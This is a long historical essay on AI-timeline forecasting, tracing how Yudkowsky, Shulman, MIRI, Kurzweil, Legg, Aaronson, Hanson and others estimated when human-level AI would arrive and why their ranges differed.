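He explained in the interview that nobody yet understood the problem of Friendly AI, the safe kind he wanted to build. A problem feels very hard when people can't see any solution, but they can't judge from that feeling how long the solution will take. A breakthrough might make the rest of the work look easy, or it might reveal another twenty years of it. Even with a complete design and a known number of staff, he could not have predicted the schedule.

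Yudkowsky expected AI to reach human-level intelligence but declined to say when, whereas Pat Hayes objected to the idea of human-level intelligence itself.

### Why "whether" could be easier than "when"

In the discussion on Baez's blog, Yudkowsky said that guessing when an intelligence explosion would occur seemed much harder to him than guessing whether it would. An example shows how this could be true. Suppose one person gives AI a 1% chance of arriving each year and another gives it a 2% chance. Their median waits differ by decades, at 69 and 34 years, but both think AI is very likely to arrive within 300 years. The first gives that a 95% chance and the second gives it a 99.8% chance.

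A LessWrong member made a similar argument in *What To Do*, a thread that XiXiDu (2011) started about Baez's choice of career. The member expected people to find ways around problems such as fuel shortages and crop failures and carry on as usual, including by repeatedly trying to build AI. Given enough time, the member argued, one attempt would succeed. Somebody replied, "If independent." The condition matters because the yearly chances add up only if each attempt has a fresh chance of working. If the same obstacle defeats every attempt, 300 years of trying may be little more likely to succeed than 30.

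In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor to show how much knowledge a precise prediction takes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. During the test, he ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the reading would climb without levelling off. He could make these predictions because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Nobody understood thinking that well, so Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to predict when an AI's self-improvement would take off. He thought people might still be able to answer the cruder question of whether it would.

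Yudkowsky also returned to Hans Moravec's hardware forecast, which had failed when supercomputers reached Moravec's figure for the brain and no AI appeared. Yudkowsky argued that even if AI depended only on hardware, the amount required was far less certain than Moore's law, and that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number."

This last argument works only if the uncertainty is very large, since even a thousandfold error about the requirement moves the date by only about fifteen years. Yudkowsky thought AI depended mostly on software anyway, and software delays have no such limit.

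### Can a Bayesian say "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky had taught many of LessWrong's readers to think like Bayesians, who express beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. He had also written an essay criticising people who say "I don't know" and refuse to give probabilities. When his remarks to Baez came up in the *What To Do* thread, one member wrote that "we seem to have caught Yudkowsky in a moment of hypocrisy".

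Another member defended him, arguing that the essay was about people who assign no probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky was refusing to concentrate his on a few years he had no reason to favour. A widely spread distribution is the technical way to say "I don't know". When he spoke to Baez, Yudkowsky had already imagined a critic insisting that a Bayesian must have a distribution, and had answered with a median of 2030. In 2013 he again conceded that even this kind of "I don't know" has to correspond to some distribution over decades, just not a tight one.

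Yudkowsky gave a related reason in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. He said that nobody can hold a well-calibrated belief that something is 99% probable without good starting assumptions and strong evidence. By that standard, a forecaster who is almost sure that AI will arrive within a particular fifteen-year period needs very informative evidence about its timing.

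The defence clears him of hypocrisy, but it doesn't make "I don't know" any more useful to the people who hear it, because people with median estimates as different as 2030 and 2080 can both say it honestly.

The defender also recalled that Yudkowsky spent about half his planning effort on futures in which the Singularity came before 2040 and half on later ones, but put a question mark after the year. Yudkowsky had told Baez 2030, so the defender probably misremembered, unless Yudkowsky gave a different year on another occasion.

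A split of effort also isn't quite the same as a median. Someone might give early dates only a 30% chance and still spend half their time preparing for them, because early dates are more urgent. But Yudkowsky gave a median of 2035 a few years later, so the difference was probably small in his case.

### Does more uncertainty mean less danger?

The defence prompted a sharper objection in *What To Do*. A member agreed that spreading out the probability was a good way to express ignorance, but pointed out that this puts less of it in the near future, so everybody should feel safer the less sure Yudkowsky was about the date.

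Some invented forecasts show when this is right:

| Forecast | Chance of arrival in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the next 20 years | 100% |
| Spread evenly over the next 100 years | 20% |
| Spread evenly over the next 500 years | 4% |
| Spread evenly over the period from 60 to 80 years ahead | 0% |

Someone who moves from the first forecast to the second should worry less about the next twenty years, while someone who moves from the last to the second should worry more, because the chance they give to AI arriving in that time rises from zero to 20%. Yudkowsky held something like the first forecast in 2001, so becoming less certain lowered his estimate of the chance of a very early arrival. It would raise the estimate of someone who had always assumed that AI was a problem for their grandchildren.

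The objection also fails if the median stays the same. Suppose a lognormal forecast has a median of 20 years, and its sigma, the measure of spread, rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The chance of arrival within 20 years is still 50%, but the chance of arrival within five years rises from 0.3% to 18%.

Even the century-wide forecast implies considerable risk in the near term. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction from AI in those twenty years is 2%. Yudkowsky had said on Baez's blog that he would switch from AI to other neglected risks if the chance of AI wiping people out were below 1%. He thought it was easily above 10%, but did not say by when. Another member wished he had given a timeframe, and asked whether he meant within fifty years.

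The member who objected also complained that "50% before 2040" doesn't sound very uncertain, but a median doesn't show how wide a forecast is. A lognormal forecast made in 2011 with a median of 2040 and a sigma of 1 doesn't reach 90% until about 2115.

### Whether the date affected what anyone should do

Yudkowsky spent most of his answer to Baez arguing that the date of AI's arrival should not decide whether to work on making it safe. He thought the outcome of AI would affect everything else, that somebody would eventually have to work out how to make it safe, and that almost nobody was working on the problem. He said he might not like being uncertain about the timescale, but his decisions did not depend on it.

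A LessWrong member called Paul disagreed in *Timescales Matter*, a 2011 reply. He accepted that the date did not matter much to a choice between AI and the environment. But he was deciding whether to spend his own life working on AI or helping to train more people who were rational and cared about others. Training people would take too long to have any effect if AI was likely within a couple of decades, and working on AI was probably pointless if it was unlikely this century. He was sceptical of both possibilities and did not trust the estimates of people at MIRI or of mainstream researchers.

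The replies gave Paul little help with the date. One person told him to give up hope of improving his estimate, since everyone was feeding different garbage into the calculation, and to get used to deciding without a better one. Another compared the choice to a strategy game in which players first build up their economy and later have to switch to the project that wins the game. This person thought a median of 2030 was annoyingly close to the point for switching, and put their own median at about 2050. Somebody recommended MIRI's forecasting tool, the Uncertain Future. Paul answered that it had not helped him much because it required estimates of too many incredibly uncertain things, such as how closely a program would have to simulate a brain. He could not produce an estimate on his own for the same reason.

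By 2013 Yudkowsky had changed his emphasis, writing that everyone at MIRI would love to know how much time was left and that the answer would be extremely useful for policy. But "unlike a number of other futurists", he did not see how they could get strong evidence about it. He expected a formal model to show only that the date was very uncertain because it depended on many uncertain things.

Yudkowsky told other forecasters, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He argued for spending research time on questions whose answers would change what people do and that researchers had a fair chance of answering. In his view, knowing when AI would arrive would change what people do, but researchers did not have a fair chance of finding out. He thought other questions might meet both conditions, such as whether an AI less capable than a human could set off an intelligence explosion,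 and how quickly an AI would be improving as it passed human level.

### Two medians 45 years apart

Yudkowsky also mentioned in that paper that his median estimate was 45 years earlier than Carl Shulman's. He wrote that they were trying to work out why, even though neither thought he could predict the decade in which AI would arrive.

In January 2013, ahartell posted *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* on LessWrong, with news about a woman who hoped to be frozen after her death. The comments turned to Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, and someone asked Carl Shulman for his own. He answered that his median estimate for roughly human-level AI, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress, was near the end of the century. He said the estimate was neither stable nor solid, and that he would change it a lot if people with good forecasting records disagreed.

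Yudkowsky was astonished by Shulman's estimate. He called it "enormously optimistic", because he thought later AI meant later doom, and said Shulman was the first halfway sane person he had heard put the median at 2100. Shulman replied that he had not meant quite that late. Yudkowsky then asked him in person for an exact year, and Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

Shulman argued from the speed of past progress. AI researchers had worked for sixty years or more while computers improved enormously, and he asked whether they were even halfway to their goal. If they were exactly halfway, they would reach it in 2073, after another sixty years at the same speed. He expected hardware to improve much more slowly later in the century, since chip makers would soon work with parts the size of atoms. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation did not seem to be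 coming much faster than before. The trends suggested that machines would need decades to match people even at many tasks that don't require general intelligence.

Shulman did not think that more intelligent researchers would arrive in time to make much difference. If scientists developed the necessary genetic methods in ten to twenty years, and parents began to use them widely ten years after that, the first children would reach their most productive age another twenty years later, between 2053 and 2063. Shulman expected most of the benefit in the last quarter of the century. He also pointed out that Sandberg's simulations of when brain emulation would arrive centred on about 2075.

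Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that AI would arrive as late as 2120 without some great catastrophe along the way, because he would have to believe many other things at once. Moore's law would have almost stopped by about 2033. Academic AI research would have stagnated, and so would the machine learning that traders used on the stock market. The experts on nanotechnology would have been far too optimistic, regulators would have blocked biotechnology indefinitely, and Sandberg would have been wrong about nearly everything to do with brain emulation.

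One reader asked why all these things had to go wrong together, and whether AI would come early if one of them went right. Another explained that Yudkowsky was describing evidence, not causes. A wet garage floor means that it probably rained and that any tools left outside have probably rusted, but the rust didn't make the floor wet.

His test was weaker than it looks. 2120 is 37 years after Shulman's median, so Shulman also gave less than even odds to AI taking that long. Several items on the list could also have a common cause. A long economic slowdown could hold back chips, biotechnology and academic research at the same time, so the whole list could be much more likely than if the items were independent.

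Kaj Sotala suspected that AI might arrive before 2100, mainly because of progress on brain implants. Researchers had already replaced the function of small parts of rats' brains, and the same devices could record how the surrounding tissue worked.

Joshua Fox, another member, was puzzled that MIRI's core researchers had not agreed on a distribution long before. He was thinking of Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal Bayesians who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky joked that he might have been out of the office that day. He had thought the estimates inside MIRI were closer together, and 2083 was outside the range he expected.

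Yudkowsky also said that if he agreed with Shulman, he would spend almost all his current time and funding on launching the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation for training people to reason better, and would write much more about biological disasters and global warming. He might still work on Friendly AI, mainly for the benefit of his successors. Paul had faced much the same choice in *Timescales Matter*. Yudkowsky's answer depended on the date, so what he had told Baez held for whether the problem deserved attention, but not for how he should spend the next ten years.

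### How the years left the paper

An early version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gave median dates of about 2035 for Yudkowsky and about 2080 for Shulman. A reader asked whether Yudkowsky had an explicit calculation behind 2035. In reply, Yudkowsky wondered whether he should remove the years and say only that the two medians were 45 years apart. He wrote that trying to time the intelligence explosion was "a huge distraction", although the probability distribution was important. The reader objected that Yudkowsky had sometimes said the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, and Yudkowsky admitted that this was a fair point. The later version, from September 2013, gives only the 45-year gap.

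Those two years put MIRI's public statement of May 2013 in a different light. Muehlhauser's rule said that nobody should be 70% sure that AI would come within 30 years, or 70% sure that it would take more than 100. Suppose that both men thought AI had a constant chance of arriving each year:

| | Median | Within 30 years of 2013 | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2035 | 61% | 96% |
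| Shulman | 2083 | 26% | 63% |

Both pass, so they could both have endorsed the rule without settling their disagreement. Muehlhauser never said he chose it for that reason.

Yudkowsky's estimates had also moved later as his range widened, a shift that people who followed only his public refusals would have missed. In 2001 his curve peaked at 2008 to 2010, seven to nine years ahead. His median was 2030 when he spoke to Baez and 2035 in 2013, so his central estimate had moved later by more than twenty years and was now 20 to 22 years ahead.

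### Did reputation play a part?

Yudkowsky had abandoned his early target dates, some of which had since passed without any AI. He would have had a personal reason to stop naming years, since he could be mocked if they proved wrong. In 2001, he had suspected some other forecasters of a similar motive, thinking that they could not bear to look foolish.

Members of Yudkowsky's own community worried about how MIRI looked to outsiders. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 LessWrong post, complained that hard-to-believe claims put people off thinking about existential risk, because they don't want to be associated with such claims. Its author was disappointed by Yudkowsky's statements about who would take over "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit him. A commenter on *Timescales Matter* wrote that even a vague connection with MIRI made it harder to argue credibly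 about the future of humanity. Someone in the *What To Do* thread thought working on self-improving AI was about as embarrassing as wearing a tinfoil hat.

These complaints were about the claim that AI might destroy the world and about how important MIRI's people seemed to think they were, not about dates. But outsiders did confuse Yudkowsky with people known for predicting when AI would arrive. In 2008, Horgan assumed he was a disciple of Kurzweil. This confusion gave Yudkowsky some reason to stress how little he knew about timing, and in 2013 he did contrast MIRI with futurists who thought they knew more.

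In that paper Yudkowsky also considered outsiders' reactions when choosing which questions to study. Although he was already convinced, he thought a formal case for an intelligence explosion was worth making because academics might find it easier to accept. So he was willing to say openly that MIRI's standing with academics affected its research, but he did not give that as a reason for leaving out dates.

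His stated reasons were that he had no good way to find the date, that knowing it would not change his choice of problem, and that arguing about it was a distraction. The reputational motive is an inference, but it may be correct, because people seldom say they are protecting their reputations and may not notice they are doing it.

His behaviour mostly counts against the idea that he wanted to avoid embarrassment. He volunteered 2030 in a published interview, and said on a public blog that AI had an easily greater than 10% chance of wiping people out. Removing 2035 from the paper fits that motive better, since he did it after a reader asked how he had arrived at the number. But it fits his own explanation equally well, because the paper was about how an intelligence explosion would unfold and a reader had already picked out a year from an aside. Both of his medians were about twenty years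 away when he gave them. Bostrom thought forecasters tend to choose dates about that far off, partly because their careers may be over by then.

### An outcome without a date

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title forecasts what will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence, but leaves open when, or whether, anyone will. Soares thought that people could almost certainly build one and hoped that governments would stop them.

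Soares explained this approach to Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares*: "I can predict the end, but not the path." His example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Soares said Szilard could have predicted that something like nuclear weapons and power stations would follow, but not that the United States would build the bomb in 1945.

The comparison works well for timing. In 1933 nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms split, so Szilard did not know which material would sustain a chain reaction, and the date depended on a discovery he could not predict. Nine years later, Fermi could predict the layer of uranium at which the reaction would start. The comparison is less useful for judging the outcome, since many people think superintelligence is possible but don't think it would kill everyone.

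Soares gave a similar reason for not knowing how far away superintelligence was. Some people had doubted that the methods behind AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would ever lead to superintelligence. Researchers then invented language models, and he expected them to invent something else if language models stopped improving. He could not tell how many more such obstacles lay ahead.

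Raskin asked when Soares would admit that he had been wrong. Soares's best guess was that a superintelligence could take over the world within a week, and he said he would concede if one had been running for five years and people were still alive. He thought fifty years was "insane". He said people could hold him to this in five years if AI progressed quickly enough, or perhaps not for twenty if it went slowly. He gave no probabilities, but his range was much shorter than the one to ten decades that Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2009.

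## People who kept to narrower estimates

While MIRI and FHI were widening their ranges, others who knew the same arguments kept to definite views. Ray Kurzweil, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg continued to name near dates, and Scott Aaronson and Robin Hanson argued for very distant ones. All five had debated Yudkowsky or spoken at the Singularity Summit, and they knew that earlier predictions of AI had failed. Influences they shared equally with MIRI can't by themselves explain why MIRI's ranges grew.

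### Kurzweil's fixed dates

Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives the 2029 date several times, as a blogger pointed out in *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006).

Kurzweil made his forecasts by extending trends. Aaronson writes in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about Kurzweil's book, that Kurzweil plots everything from the cost of DNA sequencing to the number of mobile phones on a logarithmic scale and expects the curves to continue until they hit physical limits. Kurzweil treated the Great Depression and the Second World War as brief interruptions, so he had little reason to allow for long delays.

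He also had an answer to the problem of missing software. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he argued that reverse-engineering the brain would let people write programs that think like humans. The resolution of brain scans was one of the trends he had plotted, so he could predict when the software would arrive too.

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity depends on an arbitrary threshold. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he chose the point at which the hardware being produced would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. If he had chosen a million times, and hardware doubled in power every twelve to eighteen months, the date would have been ten to fifteen years earlier. AI Impacts could not see why the Singularity should happen at the billion-times level, or why the changes he predicted for the early 2030s would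 not already have transformed the world.

Kurzweil backed the 2029 date with a public bet. In *Bet 1* (2002), he and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. The judges were to converse by text message. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) introduced the wager as the first long-term bet that the Long Now Foundation would administer.

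A bet like this is weak evidence of how narrow either man's range was. If each put up half the money, Kurzweil only had to think he was more likely than not to win. He could have thought so with a median estimate of 2028 and a long tail of later dates, and Kapor could have bet against him even if he expected AI in 2035.

The title of a talk he gave in July 2006 is better evidence of how firmly he held the date. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, the talk was about "Why We Can Be Confident" of Turing-test AI within a quarter of a century. He still gave no probabilities, so his exact level of confidence is unknown.

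Kurzweil kept his date at 2029, so the time remaining fell from 27 years when he made his bet in 2002 to 15 years in 2014. A blogger noted in 2006 that Vinge had predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years in 1993, and that thirteen years later Kurzweil still put it almost twenty-five years away. That comparison uses two different people's forecasts, so it does not show that Kurzweil had postponed his.

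Kurzweil didn't relax the test either. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly became the first program to pass a Turing test, but Kurzweil said he had not won his bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). He posted a transcript to show the program's weaknesses, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer genuinely passed.

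### Goertzel's ten years

Goertzel wanted to build general AI through his Novamente project. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left. A reporter for The New Atlantis noted that the original estimate was ten years "if we really tried".

Goertzel's countdown makes sense only if people had been really trying since 2006. If AI needed ten years of serious effort and that effort had not begun by 2009, ten years still remained. Goertzel may have been joking, but his remark turned an estimate of the effort required into a predicted date, 2016.

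In another talk from those years he suggested that computer scientists could quite possibly achieve powerful AGI by 2020, and admitted that the date would sound arbitrary. He thought Novamente might manage it in five years with enough backing, but complained that nobody was making a concerted effort to fund the field. His estimates therefore depended on how much support he assumed, and critics could not refute the shorter ones while that support was missing.

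The survey of the AGI-09 conference, which Goertzel helped to run, only weakly supports his view of funding. According to AI Impacts, a strong majority of the respondents favoured designs that integrate several approaches, as he did. But their predicted dates barely changed when they imagined a large amount of funding, so even people who shared his general approach mostly did not think that money was the main obstacle to AI.

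### Legg's yearly forecast

Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. He was a researcher at University College London when he wrote *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). In it he said that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that he had now tried to work out a probability distribution for the date.

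His most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and his 90% range was 2018 to 2036. The average was later than his old date because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He said he had become more systematic, not more pessimistic. He is one of the few forecasters who recorded a change from a single year to a distribution and explained that their beliefs had stayed the same.

Legg later described the curve as lognormal. A lognormal curve that starts in 2010 and matches his most likely year and average has a median of about 2027. The shortest span that contains 90% of it runs from about 2018 to 2037, so his numbers fit together well. The curve's sigma is only about 0.35. With the same median and a sigma of 1, he would not have reached a 90% chance until about 2071. Legg had replaced his single date with a distribution, as the people who built the Uncertain Future recommended, but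 his range was still only eighteen years wide.

He gave reasons for such a narrow range. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The remaining task was to find the right algorithms, and he thought he could see many of them coming. Leading researchers had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

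The cortex was harder, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be of much use. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. He also thought each hint from neuroscience greatly reduced the number of designs AI researchers had to consider.

Carl Shulman argued in the comments that if other people with similar ability and knowledge did not cluster around the same dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% sure that AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, general AI and the growth of computing power together, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him. He admitted that his sample was probably biased.

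Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly, especially about the 90%. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," but attributed the disagreement to Tenenbaum's background in cognitive science. Legg considered that field speculative and unlikely to help, though he said he had not had much exposure to it. That is a weak basis for dismissing an expert, but Shulman gave no technical reason to expect a later date either.

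At the end of 2011 Legg announced that his forecast had not changed, barring something like a nuclear war. But in his interview with Alexander Kruel that year, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. His lognormal curve would have reached 90% in about 2036, fourteen years earlier. Either he had become less sure of the late end without noticing, or he did not consult the curve when he answered. Even so, the range he gave Kruel spanned 32 years, about a third as wide as Armstrong's.

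Legg told TIME that he first made the prediction while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His estimate of 2028 is therefore not independent of Kurzweil's estimate of 2029.

### Aaronson's few thousand years

In his 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, which MIRI quoted, the MIT computer scientist Aaronson said that he could find no reason in principle against superintelligent machines and that the main disagreement was about the time scale. In his blog post, he allowed that people might have superintelligent AI within a century, but doubted that the Singularity was near, even if "near" meant before 2300. If forced to guess "at gunpoint", he would say that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia, though there could be surprises along the way.

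This guess came mostly from his own experience. At twelve he had tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, and got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. As a student he had programmed football-playing robots, which taught him how to make a robot pass a ball but little about intelligence. He found AI an exciting field with a very long way to go. He also rejected the assumption that a field is failing unless it is on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes.

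The reason he considered most important does not support a distant date. He was used to mathematical problems that people could state perfectly but had no idea how to solve. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's last theorem, but even their greatest predecessors could not say anything very useful about how far away the proof was. Muehlhauser used Hilbert's problems to make much the same point in 2013, and took it as a reason not to be confident of either a near or a distant date.

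Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments. He agreed that no one could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, but thought Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of slow, steady progress.

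Yudkowsky's argument is good, but it also counts against his own 2009 suggestion that a self-improving AI was "pretty obvious" within one to ten decades. If people can't judge how far away a discovery is, they can't be sure it is less than a century away.

Aaronson's estimate of "centuries or millennia" covers far more years than anything MIRI published, and it is narrow only in that it excludes the period MIRI cared about. He attached no probability to it, and the gunpoint remark suggests that he did not hold it very firmly. When Muehlhauser wrote the rule that nobody should be confident that AI is more than a hundred years away, he thanked Aaronson for his comments on the post.

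### Hanson's measure of progress

Hanson worked as an AI researcher for eight years, at Lockheed and then at NASA, before he became an economist. He began his informal poll about past progress in 2012 at a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he first gave his own answer for that field, 5% to 10% with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field for two decades roughly agreed.

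He then asked experts in other subfields the same question and added their answers to the post. The last column assumes that progress continues at the same speed.

| Subfield | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Time left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and uncertainty | Hanson and a few others, 2012 | 5–10% | 180–380 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
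| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 years |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,900 years |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,900 years |

Hanson concluded in 2012 that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. He kept adding answers to the post until 2017 but did not revise that conclusion there. Shulman used a similar argument from past progress to put his own median at 2083.

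The method's advantage is that experts know more about the past twenty years of their own subfield than about the next fifty years of AI. Hanson also asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might have redefined it to include only the parts that had gone well.

But nobody has a scale for measuring "5% of the way". The extrapolation also assumes that each remaining step will take as long as each completed one. Dollar thought that robotic grasping was speeding up, and from 2015 three more of Hanson's respondents reported acceleration in the previous few years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that such a small sample might have happened to include slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress.

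The answers also don't show how many of the subfields have to reach human level. If AI needs all of them, it will arrive only when the slowest gets there, which could take two thousand years. If a single general method could solve them all, their separate rates of progress might be of little use for predicting the date. Hanson was confident in his answer only if rates stayed the same, and most of his uncertainty was about dates more than a hundred years away.

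### What separated them from MIRI and FHI

Knowing about past failed predictions did not make these people widen their ranges, partly because they remembered different ones. Legg recalled sceptics telling him in 1990 and 2000 that supercomputers could not keep improving exponentially for another decade. They were wrong both times, which made him trust the trend more. Aaronson remembered that almost everything people wrote before 1950 about the twenty-first century now seemed quaint.

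Familiarity with research on biased judgement does not distinguish the two groups either. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on the subject. Aaronson had read it for two years and said he still did not know how to predict the future impartially.

The forecasters' jobs seem to matter more. Goertzel and Legg wanted to build AI and gave early dates, as Yudkowsky had when he was trying to build it. Hanson and Aaronson had left AI research and gave late ones. A builder sees a path that outsiders don't, and may overrate it. But Legg had settled on his date while he was a software engineer, before doing the research he later used to defend it, so in his case the early date may have led to his research career. And Kurzweil based his dates on his charts, not on a design of his own.

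Their audiences explain less of why these people kept to narrower estimates. Kurzweil wrote for the general public and Goertzel had a project to fund, so both had reasons to give a definite and exciting date. But Legg presented a scenario for the early 2020s to about fifty people at a London transhumanist meeting in October 2009, and argued about his forecast with Shulman on his blog. He and Hanson were addressing much the same people as MIRI, and neither adopted its ranges.

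Legg worried about the dangers of AI but still kept his estimate for its arrival in the late 2020s. He told Kruel that AI was his number one risk for the century, and he had won a $10,000 prize from MIRI's Canadian branch.

The clearest difference is in how they treated experts who disagreed with them. Armstrong took the disagreement as a reason to widen his range. Legg, when Shulman pressed him on it, thought it arose because most experts did not follow both neuroscience and machine learning. Kurzweil trusted his curves in much the same way, and Hanson thought measured progress was better evidence than experts' guesses about dates. Legg, Kurzweil and Hanson each relied mainly on one kind of evidence, and their ranges could stay narrow, or far from the present, as long as they trusted it.
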